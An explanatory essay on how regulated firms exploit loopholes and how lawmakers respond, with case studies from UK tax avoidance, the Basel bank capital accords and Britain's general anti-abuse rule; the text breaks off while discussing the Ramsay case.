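# Regulatory loopholes and adaptive regulation: how rules are circumvented, rewritten and delegated to expert bodies

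## What a loophole is and how rule-makers can respond

A regulatory loophole is a gap between a rule's wording and its makers' purpose that someone can use without breaking the rule. Loopholes appear wherever a rule costs people money and its wording leaves them room to avoid it. They are found in tax, banking, pollution control, data protection and, lately, artificial intelligence. Lawmakers often respond by rewriting the rule. They may also pass a broad clause against avoidance, or let an expert body (a specialist agency, panel or committee that writes, updates, applies or advises on rules) change the details. Regulated firms then study the new arrangement, and the contest can last for decades.

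### Avoidance, evasion and arbitrage

For example, employers and employees in the United Kingdom both pay national insurance, a levy on earnings that funds state benefits. Some financial firms began to pay part of their salaries as large bonuses in shares, on which nobody owed national insurance and which staff could turn into cash at once. The government extended the levy to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". The firms then switched to paying in fine wine, which also had a clear price and ready buyers but was not traded on a recognised exchange. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes this case and several others.

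The loophole is the gap between the levy's purpose, which was to cover pay of every kind, and its wording, which refers to recognised exchanges. Using the loophole is avoidance, which complies with the wording of the law. If the firms had paid in cash and left it off the payroll, that would have been evasion, which breaks the law, usually with concealment. The bankers did the same work and ended up with much the same money, so paying them in wine was also regulatory arbitrage, which means restructuring an activity to bring it under a lighter rule without changing its economic substance.

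McBarnet calls the practice "creative compliance" and stresses that compliance is only a claim until a court has ruled. The claim often succeeds because no authority contests it. Even when a scheme loses in court, its users tend to escape the penalties and disgrace of fraud because they applied the law, however badly, rather than ignoring it. Clients pay advisers partly for this protection.

Some loopholes are oversights. Drafters make mistakes and cannot foresee every case; it is hard to imagine that anyone in government wanted to spare wine. Others start as deliberate exemptions. When the UK government proposed to charge value added tax (VAT, a sales tax that businesses can reclaim on what they buy) on household fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but left them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the VAT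 and sold the institution hot water, which carried no VAT. The government had exempted water deliberately, and the institutions used that exemption to avoid VAT on their heating.

An exemption is not a loophole if people use it as its makers expected, even if critics dislike it. Legislatures trade exemptions for votes, and one that an industry lobbied for may have the effect lawmakers agreed to. The same test applies to thresholds, the numbers above which a duty begins to apply. Lawmakers who exempt firms with fewer than fifty staff intend to spare small firms, so a firm of ninety that splits in two to qualify is using a loophole. The distinction affects who may close the gap. An agency that closes an oversight can claim to be carrying out the legislature's wishes, but one that closes an exemption lawmakers bargained for is overriding them.

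### What rules and standards cost

Much of the wine story depends on the choice between a rule and a standard. A rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers fix in advance, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour. A standard is one whose content a judge or official settles when applying it, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) asked when each is the cheaper way to govern conduct.

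For Kaplow, rules and standards differ in when the content of the law is worked out. Lawmakers work out a rule's content once, in advance, for every case they mean to cover, including cases that never arise. With a standard, they postpone that work, so each person who wants to obey must predict what a court will decide, perhaps by paying a lawyer, and each court must work out the content afresh. Rules therefore tend to cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Since the cost of creation is incurred once and the cost of application recurs, the better choice depends on how often the law will be used. A rule suits conduct that millions of people engage in every day, but a detailed rule for rare and varied conduct would mostly go unused, so a standard is the better choice there.

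Kaplow adds that people who can easily find out what the law requires are more likely to act on it, so a rule may shape conduct more closely than a standard whose content is settled only after they act. He also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of detail, since a rule can have many exceptions and a standard can depend on a single factor. Rules are known for being overinclusive (they forbid harmless acts) and underinclusive (they allow harmful ones), partly because crude rules are compared with subtle standards. In these terms, a loophole is a gap in an underinclusive rule that someone has looked for.

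To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose that a rule costs 10 million to write and 1,000 each time someone uses it, while a standard costs 1 million to write and 10,000 per use. The rule costs 9 million more to write but saves 9,000 per use, so after 1,000 uses each has cost 11 million.

If firms find loopholes in the rule and the regulator rewrites it three times at 3 million per rewrite, the rule's fixed cost rises to 19 million, the initial gap to 18 million, and the break-even point to 2,000 uses.

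| Number of uses | Rule, never rewritten | Standard | Rule, rewritten three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.5 million | 6 million | 19.5 million |
| 1,000 | 11 million | 11 million | 20 million |
| 1,500 | 11.5 million | 16 million | 20.5 million |
| 2,000 | 12 million | 21 million | 21 million |
| 3,000 | 13 million | 31 million | 22 million |

A regulator who expected 1,500 uses would have chosen the rule, but after three rewrites it would have cost more than the standard. At 3,000 uses the rule is still much cheaper. These figures understate the cost of the rule because they leave out any harm the avoiders did, or tax they kept, before each rewrite took effect. They also assume that the text stays as easy to use. If the patches doubled the cost per use to 2,000, the break-even point would rise again, to 2,250 uses. On the other hand, the figures include no extra cost for avoidance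 under the standard, and well-advised firms do contest standards in court.

Nicholas Almendares and Michael Gilbert argue in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* that switching from rules to standards can raise compliance, although standards are usually thought to be more expensive to enforce and therefore to lower it. When an authority leaves breaches of a clear rule unpunished, everyone can see that it lacks the means to act, and people learn how far they can go. When it fails to act under a standard, people cannot tell whether it is weak or thought the conduct acceptable, and some comply because of that uncertainty. This works only while the authority's weakness stays hidden, so it is hard for a government to rely on for long.

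### How certain are precise rules?

Kaplow's case for rules rests on their being easy to read. McBarnet and her co-author Christopher Whelan argue that precise rules provide less certainty than drafters hope. Sol Picciotto (2004), in *Constructing Compliance*, a study of avoidance in international tax, quotes their view that law is "complex and elusive, open to different interpretations", and its application to particular facts even more so. On this account, clear, narrow, literal rules do not end avoidance, because they give avoiders specific wording to work around.

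In the 1980s, well-known companies in Britain routinely used a loophole to keep borrowings out of their group accounts. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its published accounts, and the Companies Act 1985 defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent either owned more than half of the equity capital or controlled the composition of the board. Advisers designed companies that met neither test. In a simple version, the parent took all the ordinary shares and its bank took an equal amount of preference shares, so the parent held exactly half. Each side appointed half the directors, so the parent did not control the board's composition, but its directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. The parent therefore ran the company while keeping the company's borrowings out of the group accounts. Accountants called such a company an orphan subsidiary.

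Those two tests caused trouble because they were clear enough for an adviser to use as instructions for avoiding the rule. Other rules are uncertain because they depend on a word that only looks plain. Britain, for example, taxed the worldwide income of its residents, but no statute said when a company was resident. In 1906 the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided that the De Beers mining company was resident in Britain because its directors took the important decisions in London, although it was formed under South African law and had its head office and mines at Kimberley. In 1929 the same test meant that a company formed in Britain but controlled from abroad was not resident. Picciotto remarks that foreigners could then use Britain as something of a tax haven. Parliament ended that in 1988.

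Repeated patching makes matters worse. Every amendment adds definitions and exceptions with boundaries of their own, and commentators whom Picciotto cites argue that this complexity breeds the uncertainty that detailed drafting was supposed to remove. Picciotto goes further than McBarnet and Whelan. In the published version of *Constructing Compliance*, he faults even sociological studies of regulation for assuming that everybody agrees on a rule's core meaning and disputes only the grey areas. He thinks people also disagree about the core, because they disagree about what the rule is for. The meat importer Sir William Vestey, whose group had moved its headquarters to Argentina in 1915 to escape wartime British taxes, told a royal commission that he wanted only equality with foreign competitors, who sold heavily in Britain and paid almost no income tax there. He saw himself as correcting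 for an unfair rule, while the tax office saw him as an avoider.

Much of this is consistent with Kaplow's argument, because a rule with doubtful edges may still cost less to follow than a standard that is doubtful throughout. A payroll clerk, for example, has no trouble applying national insurance rules to ordinary wages. Avoiders, though, seek out the doubtful edges and choose the cases where the most money is at stake, so the average cost per use is a poor guide to the cases that a regulator has most reason to worry about.

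The other challenge to Kaplow's scheme comes from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who argued in *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003) that rules and standards grow more alike in use. When a rule gives an absurd result in a case, officials tend to make an exception, and a rule with enough exceptions works rather like a standard. Judges who repeatedly apply a standard fall back on tests, checklists and presumptions, which harden into rules. Schauer called this hardening "rulification" in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (2005).

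American courts show both the drift from standards toward rules and resistance to it. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) describes how lower courts develop subsidiary rules to help them apply a Supreme Court standard, and how the Supreme Court has in several cases told them to stop and apply the standard itself.

If Schauer is right, the choice of form matters less than Kaplow's model implies. Suppose, in the same illustration, that after 500 uses the courts have settled enough questions to halve the standard's cost per use to 5,000. The break-even point with a rule that is never rewritten then moves from 1,000 uses to 1,625. But convergence is only a tendency, and numerical rules converge less than verbal ones. The advisers who built orphan subsidiaries relied on officials and auditors reading "more than half" literally, so that a holding of exactly half did not count.

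### The main replies to circumvention

The obvious response to a loophole is to amend the text. This keeps the certainty of a rule, and ordinary users can still learn the law by reading it. But an amendment deals only with the last workaround, as the move from shares to wine shows, and the regulator has to repeat the work for each new one.

Regulating by purpose means writing the aim into the law and judging arrangements by their substance. Parliament took this approach to orphan subsidiaries in the Companies Act 1989, with a definition based on whether one company in fact dominated another in which it had a stake. Accounting regulators did something similar with a standard on off-balance-sheet financing, built on the principle that companies should report the substance of their transactions. This approach makes the law less predictable. Picciotto supports a compromise from the criminologist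 John Braithwaite, in which rule-makers state a broad principle and attach detailed rules as examples, making clear that the examples are not exhaustive.

An anti-avoidance clause leaves the detailed rules in place and lets an authority disregard arrangements that people made to escape them. Australia has long had a general one for tax, and the United Kingdom enacted its own in 2013. Lawmakers sometimes pair such clauses with a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the authority draws automatically unless the regulated party disproves it, so the party that already holds the evidence has to produce it. McBarnet's warning applies here, because an authority cannot punish anyone for a scheme until it has contested the claim that the scheme complies. A powerful clause may therefore change little if the authority seldom litigates.

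A more modest response is to require firms or their advisers to tell the authority about certain schemes, lawful or not. Promoters of British tax schemes have had to do this since 2004. Disclosure does not close a loophole by itself, but it lets the regulator learn of new workarounds sooner.

A law that lists forbidden acts allows anything its drafters failed to imagine. Rule-makers can instead require a licence in advance, as with the sale of new medicines, so that unforeseen cases stay forbidden until somebody approves them. This causes delay and paperwork for harmless applicants. Firms also shift their effort to arguing that their product does not need a licence.

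Finally, a legislature can delegate, giving another body the power to fill in or change the detail of a law. Specialists can then rewrite the rules without waiting for parliamentary time. In the illustration, this lowers the price and shortens the delay of each rewrite, but doesn't reduce the number of rewrites needed. The size of both reductions depends on the procedure the specialists must follow.

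### How agencies and the European Commission change rules

An American agency can make binding rules only where Congress has authorized it by statute. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual procedure. The agency publishes a proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and invites written comments from anyone, usually for 30 to 60 days. It must consider the comments, answer the significant ones, and publish a final rule with an explanation of its basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The White House reviews the most important rules before publication, and opponents can ask a court to strike a rule down because it exceeds the statute or because the agency has not explained it reasonably. The process often takes more than a year.

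That openness has a drawback when an agency wants to close a loophole, because the proposal tells firms which gap it intends to close and gives them months to exploit it fully. The Act lets an agency skip the prior steps if it has good cause, which courts tend to read narrowly, and exempts military and foreign affairs functions altogether. Agencies in these situations often issue an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites public comment afterwards; the agency can then confirm or revise it. But people are already subject to the rule when the agency learns of its drafting mistakes.

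In the European Union the nearest equivalent is the delegated act, by which the European Commission, the EU's executive, changes non-essential parts of a law under powers the law gives it. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires lawmakers to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of those powers. The Commission consults experts from the member states, usually publishes its draft online for four weeks of public feedback, and adopts the act. It then sends the act to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either can block the act by objecting within a period set by the parent law, often two months with the option of two more. If neither objects, the act enters into force. The lawmakers can also keep the right to revoke the Commission's powers.

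The Commission can also adopt implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law across the member states. As Thibault Schrepel points out in *Adaptive Regulation* (2026), these acts cannot amend the law, not even its non-essential elements.

An American agency may completely rewrite its own rules, but it cannot change the statute. Where lawmakers allow it, the European Commission may amend non-essential parts of the legislation itself, typically an annex or a threshold.

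### Adaptive regulation and future-proof drafting

Adaptive regulation has built-in means of observing its effects and changing in response. Delegation gives a body the power to change a rule, but that body may never check the rule's effects. Schrepel, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, divides adaptive regulation into four parts and uses them to compare recent EU digital laws. The first is monitoring, which covers whether regulators must collect data on the law's effects and whether they receive the data quickly and in machine-readable form. The second is triggers, such as set indicators or review dates, and whether a review is compulsory when they arrive. The third is the route for change, including whether changes must go through the full legislature or can take a faster route, whether they can alter core definitions or only annexes, and whether they can loosen the law as well as tighten it.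 The fourth is institutional learning, which covers who is responsible for proposing revisions, who else may start one, and whether anybody must consult outsiders or estimate the consequences beforehand.

He contrasts this with "future-proof" drafting, which tries to write law broadly enough to fit whatever comes along. A serious argument for that approach is that courts can stretch such broad principles to new facts, so mechanisms for adapting the law add procedure without benefit. Schrepel replies with the example of the EU's AI Act. Its first draft, of April 2021, sorted AI systems by purpose. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the general-purpose models behind it had no single purpose to sort by. He argues that interpretation could not solve this problem and that lawmakers had to add a new chapter, which they could do fairly easily because they had not yet adopted the law.

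The episode is good evidence against relying on breadth, but weaker evidence for the instruments usually called adaptive regulation, because ordinary legislation rescued the AI Act, at a lucky moment. Had the law already been in force, the Commission could not have replaced its organising idea through a delegated act, which may change only non-essential elements. The fast routes work when a threshold has become too low or a list is missing an item. They cannot fix a framework that has stopped making sense, and for that even Schrepel's own scheme depends on the slower route through the legislature.

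He concedes that flexibility also has drawbacks. If officials can alter a law at will, people cannot plan around it, and enforcement can become arbitrary. He therefore emphasizes procedure, so that laws change in an orderly way. He also accepts that consulting regulated parties, which gives officials practical knowledge they lack, risks capture, where an industry steers the body that oversees it. Firms may then find it easier to help rewrite a rule than to search it for loopholes.

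## Bank capital rules from 1988 to the present

Bank regulators have been rewriting one set of numerical limits since 1988, and banks have found ways around each version. The limits concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from money shareholders paid in and profits the bank has kept. A bank with 100 billion of loans might fund them with 92 billion of deposits and other borrowing and 8 billion of capital. If borrowers fail to repay 5 billion, the shareholders absorb the loss and the depositors lose nothing, but if borrowers fail to repay 10 billion, the bank owes more than it has.

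Bankers usually want less capital than regulators would like. If this bank earns 1 billion a year, its shareholders make 12.5% on 8 billion of capital, but almost 25% if they put in only 4 billion and the bank borrows the rest. Most tax systems also let companies deduct interest but not dividends, and depositors insured by the state do not ask for a higher rate when the bank takes more risk. A minimum capital requirement therefore raises the cost of every loan, and a bank can justify large legal fees to find a way of lending that escapes it.

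### The 1988 accord and the 364-day facility

The first international minimum for bank capital came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, then from twelve countries, who meet in Basel, Switzerland. The committee wanted to make banks sounder and to stop banks in lenient countries from undercutting the others. Its *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), usually known as the Basel accord or Basel I, set the minimum at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets from the end of 1992. At least half had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest could be weaker forms of capital, such as long-term debt that ranks behind a bank's other borrowing.

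For each item of business, the calculation was:

capital = exposure × conversion factor × risk weight × 8%

The risk weight depended mainly on who owed the money. It was 0% for governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It was 20% for banks in those countries, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for private companies. The conversion factor applied to promises that did not yet appear on the balance sheet. A guarantee of someone else's debt counted in full. A commitment to lend counted at 50% if it ran for more than a year, and at 0% if it ran for a year or less or if the bank could cancel it at any time.

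For 100 million of credit to a company, this gives:

| What the bank provides | Conversion factor | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loan | 100% | 100% | 8 million |
| A commitment to lend, lasting more than a year | 50% | 100% | 4 million |
| A commitment to lend, lasting 364 days | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The Committee explained that it used the length of a commitment as a rough proxy for risk, and that it exempted short commitments because they carried so little. This was sensible for a company that needed a credit line for a few months, but one that wanted a line for five years could sign for 364 days and renew every year, and the bank needed no capital until the company drew the money. If each million of capital costs a bank 100,000 a year more than borrowing would, avoiding the 4 million capital requirement on a 100 million line saves 400,000 a year, which may be more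 than a strong company would pay for the line.

The lighter capital charge had some basis, since a bank that renews a credit line annually can drop a customer whose business is failing. But companies tend to draw on their credit lines when other lenders have turned them away, and the bank has to lend until the 364 days are up. A bank that rolled a line over for years was using the exemption as a loophole, though its contract might look exactly the same as one for the short-term needs the rule-makers expected.

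The Committee took 29 years to remove the gap from its rules, and banks in some countries still do not apply the correction. Its second accord, Basel II, agreed in 2004, raised the conversion factor for commitments of up to a year to 20%, so the 364-day line in the table would need 1.6 million of capital. Its final package of 2017 set the factor at 40% for ordinary commitments of any length, which raises the requirement to 3.2 million, and at 10% even for lines that the bank can cancel at will.

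The accord's other weakness was that it gave loans to all private companies the same 100% risk weight. A loan to a solid manufacturer required as much capital as a loan to a shaky property developer, but the manufacturer paid less interest. Banks therefore had a reason to keep risky loans and move safe ones elsewhere.

### Conduits

One of those places was the conduit, a company that a bank sets up to buy and hold loans and securities that take three to five years to pay off. The conduit raises the money by selling asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that usually falls due within 30 days, and repays each batch by selling another. Money market funds buy most of this debt. The bank takes a fee or any remaining profit.

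Money market funds would not lend to a shell company on these terms unless somebody stood behind it, so the sponsoring bank gave a guarantee. If the bank promised to repay the paper whatever happened to the assets, regulators required as much capital as if the assets were on its own books, which was 8 million per 100 million at the full risk weight. Most banks instead gave a liquidity guarantee, a promise to buy the paper back at full price as long as the conduit's assets were not in default. The contracts defined default by a slow-moving measure, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments, so the paper almost always fell due before the assets counted as being in default. The bank, rather than the investors, therefore bore nearly all the risk, but its capital requirement was at most a tenth of the normal one because the guarantee was written as a short-term commitment to lend.

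Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, collected data on every such conduit from January 2001 to December 2009 to test whether banks sponsored them to save capital. The market's history suggested that they did. Growth stalled in 2001, when regulators considered a higher charge after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had used similar structures to hide its debts. In July 2004 American regulators made the lighter charge permanent. The conduits' outstanding paper rose from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, more than the stock of US Treasury bills. Banks based in Spain and Portugal, which did not allow the lighter charge, did not sponsor conduits.

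They then looked at commercial banks with more than $50 billion of assets between 2001 and 2006. Banks with little equity relative to their total assets issued more paper with liquidity guarantees, and this held when they compared each bank with itself over time. Paper with other kinds of guarantee, which saved no capital, did not show this pattern. Issuance was also much less strongly linked to the official ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, as one would expect if conduits let banks run down their real equity while the official figure stayed steady.

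Weakly capitalised banks favoured the one form of guarantee that cut their capital charge. Banks may have good reasons to give guarantees, since the sponsor usually knows more about the assets than the investors do, and bearing the losses gives it a reason to choose carefully. That is a reason to keep some of the risk, but it does not explain why these banks preferred that form of guarantee.

The structure broke down on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate on conduits' overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the rate at which American banks lend to each other. Investors stopped renewing, and by December the amount of paper outstanding had fallen to $833 billion. Conduits with weaker guarantees, such as those that let the conduit postpone repayment for up to 60 days, had the most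 trouble selling new paper.

The banks bore the losses on the conduits' assets, so the conduits had not really moved risk off the banks' books. Acharya and his co-authors found from announcements by the rating agency Moody's that only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. Every investor with a liquidity guarantee got back the full amount. The researchers put the banks' losses at between $68 billion and $204 billion by assuming that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, so the range only illustrates the scale. Share prices are firmer evidence. In the three days around the BNP Paribas announcement, the shares of a bank whose conduit paper equalled its entire equity lost about 1.1 percentage points more than those of a bank with none, and over a month the difference was 2.3 points.

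American regulators withdrew the exemption in January 2010, five and a half years after making it permanent. The Basel Committee had raised its own capital charge for these short guarantees in 2009.

### Letting banks measure their own risk

By then Basel II was in force in Europe. The Basel Committee had reasonably concluded from the first accord that if banks exploit the difference between the official risk weight and the real risk, the weight should be made more accurate. Because banks knew most about their borrowers, a bank could use its own estimates with its supervisor's approval. For each loan it estimated the probability that the borrower would default within a year and, under the advanced version, how much the borrower would owe at default and how much the bank would lose. A Committee formula turned these estimates into a capital charge. Smaller or less sophisticated banks could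 stay with a standardised approach, with weights that were fixed or based on credit ratings.

This closed one gap but let banks reduce their capital requirements by lowering their estimates of default risk. A bank that lends 100 million to a large company for two and a half years, and would lose 45% of it in a default, needs about 7.4 million of capital under the Basel II formula if the chance of default is 1% a year. If the chance is 0.5%, it needs about 5.6 million. Lowering the estimate by half a percentage point therefore cuts the requirement by nearly a quarter, and nobody can check the estimate until there are several years of data on defaults.

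Germany introduced the model-based approach in 2007. Banks that adopted it moved their portfolios over in stages, so Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, could use records of individual German loans to compare the model-based and standardised approaches within the same bank. In the 2016 version of the paper, they found that the estimates banks gave to regulators understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often, yet had lower risk weights.

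Bad luck could explain part of the understatement, since banks built their models in good years and a recession followed. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the understatement was greater at banks that gained more from it. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that their loan officers had a more accurate estimate of the risk than the regulator received.

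The change also shifted lending to large banks that adopted models, whose capital charges fell, from small banks that had not adopted them. In the 2014 version, Behn and colleagues concluded that simpler rules might work better. That goes further than their evidence, because they compared a complex rule with a somewhat simpler one in a single country, and the simpler one was close to the system that had produced the 364-day facility.

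Banks had already been using their own models for the securities they trade, under a 1996 amendment to the first accord. These models estimate value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to stay below on 99 days out of 100. Supervisors later compare this estimate with actual results and count each day with a larger loss as a breach. An accurate model should produce two or three breaches in a year of about 250 trading days. The capital charge was the reported value at risk times a multiplier, which was 3 for up to four breaches in the past year and rose in steps to 4 for ten or more.

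The penalty stops rising too early to deter under-reporting on its own. If a bank's true value at risk is 10 million, an honest report leads to a charge of 30 million. If the bank reports 5 million and has enough breaches to reach the top multiplier, the charge is only 20 million. At that point the supervisor should presume that the model is faulty and can order changes or withdraw approval, so deterrence depends on the supervisor's willingness to confront the bank.

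Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, tested whether banks understate this figure when they most need the saving. They compared each bank's equity with its number of breaches in the next quarter and found substantially more breaches after equity had fallen. In their 2014 draft, banks had three times as many breaches after equity fell by one standard deviation.

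Bank equity falls in turbulent markets, which also cause breaches even when banks report their risk honestly. The researchers therefore looked at a point where the Basel rules sharply increase the expected benefit of under-reporting, and found that breaches followed that incentive too. The effect was strongest when the whole financial system was under strain and at banks with large trading operations. In *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), a World Economic Forum summary for general readers, they write that the figures are least informative to regulators "when accurate risk measurement is most important".

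A bank can under-report its risk without making a false entry. It chooses how to simulate losses, how many years of past prices to use and over what period to measure a loss, and experts can defend several options for each. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, collected these choices by hand and found that banks with low equity tended to pick the less conservative methods. Each choice complies with the rules, so the avoidance is visible only in the pattern of choices.

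### Crude limits behind refined ones

After the financial crisis the Committee still let banks use their own models, but Basel III, which it agreed in stages between 2010 and 2017, added two simple limits. These are meant to ensure that a bank that supplies its own risk estimates also satisfies a rule that does not depend on them.

The leverage ratio requires a bank to hold core capital, called Tier 1, of at least 3% of its total exposures, whatever their risk. Exposures include commitments and guarantees as well as assets on the balance sheet. The output floor limits how much a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its models and again with the standardised approach, and the first total may not fall below 72.5% of the second, so models can reduce the requirement by at most 27.5%.

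The two limits constrain different things. Under Basel III, a bank needs Tier 1 capital of 6% of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer that brings the total to 8.5%.

| | Risk-weighted assets, standardised | Risk-weighted assets, own models | Tier 1 needed under models | Tier 1 needed under the floor | Tier 1 needed under the leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 60 billion | 50 billion | **4.25 billion** | 3.70 billion | 3.00 billion |
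| Bank B | 60 billion | 30 billion | 2.55 billion | **3.70 billion** | 3.00 billion |
| Bank C | 30 billion | 25 billion | 2.13 billion | 1.85 billion | **3.00 billion** |

Each bank must meet the highest of its three figures, shown in bold. Bank B's models are optimistic, but the floor cancels most of the benefit, and making them more optimistic would gain it nothing. The floor does not affect Bank C, whose models are close to the standardised result. Bank C holds mostly assets to which regulators give low weights, and the leverage ratio protects against the chance that those weights are wrong. Neither limit affects Bank A, which can still reduce its capital requirement by lowering its estimates until it reaches the floor.

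The objection to crude rules is that they bring back the problem that refined rules were meant to solve. Suppose Bank C sells 10 billion of government bonds with a zero weight and lends the money to companies at a weight of 100%. Its risk-weighted assets under its models rise to 35 billion, which requires 2.98 billion of Tier 1. The leverage ratio already requires 3 billion, so the bank needs no extra capital for the added corporate risk. The Committee anticipated this problem in 1988, when it considered a leverage ratio, which it called a gearing ratio. It preferred risk weights partly because they do not discourage banks from holding safe, liquid assets.

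Banks have also exploited the way the leverage ratio is measured. Some regulators looked only at the last day of each quarter, so banks in those countries cut back their short-term lending against securities for a few days around that date, then resumed it. The Committee criticised this in 2018 and later required large banks to publish daily averages for that lending. In November 2025 American regulators loosened the extra leverage requirement for the largest banks, arguing that it discouraged them from dealing in government bonds.

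A simple limit works as a backstop only if it covers the places to which banks can move business. The United States had a leverage ratio for its banks long before 2007, but it covered only assets on the balance sheet and so missed the off-balance-sheet conduits.

The argument for keeping both kinds of rule is that tricks for satisfying one tend to run up against the other. Shifting into riskier loans lets a bank take more risk without needing more capital under the leverage ratio, but it raises risk-weighted assets. Understating risk lowers risk-weighted assets but doesn't help with the leverage ratio. A bank can do some of each, as Bank C does, but only until it reaches the second limit. Keeping both rules adds complexity, since a large bank has to do several sets of calculations and its requirement depends on which limit binds.

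### An expert body with no legal force

The Basel Committee, which designed these rules, cannot make law. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force. The 1988 text was written as a set of recommendations, and each country could decide how to apply them, with or without legislation. No legislature has given the Committee any power, so it does not hold delegated authority in the way American agencies or the European Commission do. The Committee has grown to 45 members from 28 jurisdictions. Its influence comes from these members, who run the national supervisors and have promised to follow what they agree, and from each country's reluctance to have its banks look weaker than others.

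Since 2012 the Committee has also published reviews of how faithfully members have implemented the standards. In 2014 it graded the European Union "materially non-compliant" on the main Basel III capital rules. The EU faced no penalty and kept much of what the reviewers had criticised.

The arrangement lets specialists agree on detailed text without waiting for thirty parliaments, but applying the text is then subject to delay. The members settled the final part of Basel III in December 2017 and planned to apply it from 2022, then postponed the start to 2023 during the pandemic. Few of the largest jurisdictions met either date.

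The European Union moved before the United States and the United Kingdom. Its law has applied since January 2025 and phases in the output floor, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030. Temporary concessions soften the floor. For example, banks can use a lower risk weight when calculating it for loans to unrated companies that they judge to be sound. The Commission has used delegated acts to postpone the new rules on trading risk twice, most recently to January 2027, because it did not want European banks to face them before American ones. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank supervisor, moved its start date in steps from January 2025 to January 2027, and it said the last delay was to wait for clarity about American plans. The UK floor also reaches 72.5% in 2030, and the new rules for trading models start a year after the rest.

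The United States has taken longest. In 2010 Congress required the largest banks to meet at least the capital requirement for ordinary banks, whatever their own models showed, which in effect set a floor of 100%. Since then they have calculated their requirements both with their models and under the ordinary rules. In 2023 the Federal Reserve (the central bank) and two other regulators proposed rules that would have raised requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16%. According to *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, that plan failed because Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors opposed it. A softer version in 2024, which would have raised requirements for the very largest banks by an estimated 9%, was not adopted either.

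In March 2026 the three agencies tried again with proposals that lower requirements. Banks with at least $700 billion in assets would make one calculation instead of two, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) notes that the plan removes banks' own models for credit risk and for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. Removing the credit models, which the EU and the UK keep but subject to a floor, deals with the behaviour Behn and his co-authors found more thoroughly than any floor could. But the agencies moved in the banks' direction on how much capital the new weights require. They estimate that a companion rule for other banks would cut Tier 1 requirements by 4.3% at the banking subsidiaries of large regional groups and by 7.1%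 at banks with less than $100 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve's board is due to vote on the final rules on 10 December 2026, according to an investors' newsletter (Gayed 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). Approval would settle the US version nine years after the Committee agreed on the standard. The proposal gives the biggest banks another five years to phase in the change.

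The package also raises the threshold at which the market-risk rules start to apply, from $1 billion to $5 billion of trading business. Inflation pushes more banks over fixed dollar thresholds each year, and Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve official in charge of supervision, told Congress on 1 December that some had not changed in four decades. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), her staff are preparing a proposal to adjust the Federal Reserve's own thresholds every five years by a set formula. This small piece of adaptive regulation would let those thresholds change without a new rule each time.

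## The United Kingdom's general anti-avoidance rule for tax

Bank regulators responded to avoidance mostly by adding numerical requirements. Tax authorities have done the same, but they also have the longest experience with anti-avoidance clauses. The UK's clause has applied since 17 July 2013 and combines a broad standard with a panel of outside experts. It is officially called the general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) because it covers only the more extreme kinds of avoidance.

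### Reading tax law by its purpose

British judges long read tax statutes literally and let taxpayers keep any tax advantage the wording allowed. The best-known case concerned the Duke of Westminster, who replaced part of his gardener's wages with payments under a deed, which he could deduct from his taxable income. In May 1935 the House of Lords accepted the arrangement, and Lord Tomlin said that every man was entitled to order his affairs so as to pay less tax.

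The US Supreme Court had ruled differently four months earlier, in *Gregory v. Helvering*. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another business, and she wanted to sell those shares herself. If her company had handed them over directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead it moved them into a new company, which passed them to her and closed within days. She claimed that this was a corporate reorganisation, which the statute exempted. The court agreed that she had followed the wording but applied what lawyers call purposive interpretation, holding that Congress had meant the exemption for companies reorganising an actual business.

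The House of Lords moved in the same direction in 1981, in the *Ramsay* case. A farming company with a taxable gain had bought a ready-made set of circular transactions that produced a loss to set against the gain and a matching, supposedly exempt profit. The judges looked at the transactions as a whole and found neither a profit nor a loss.

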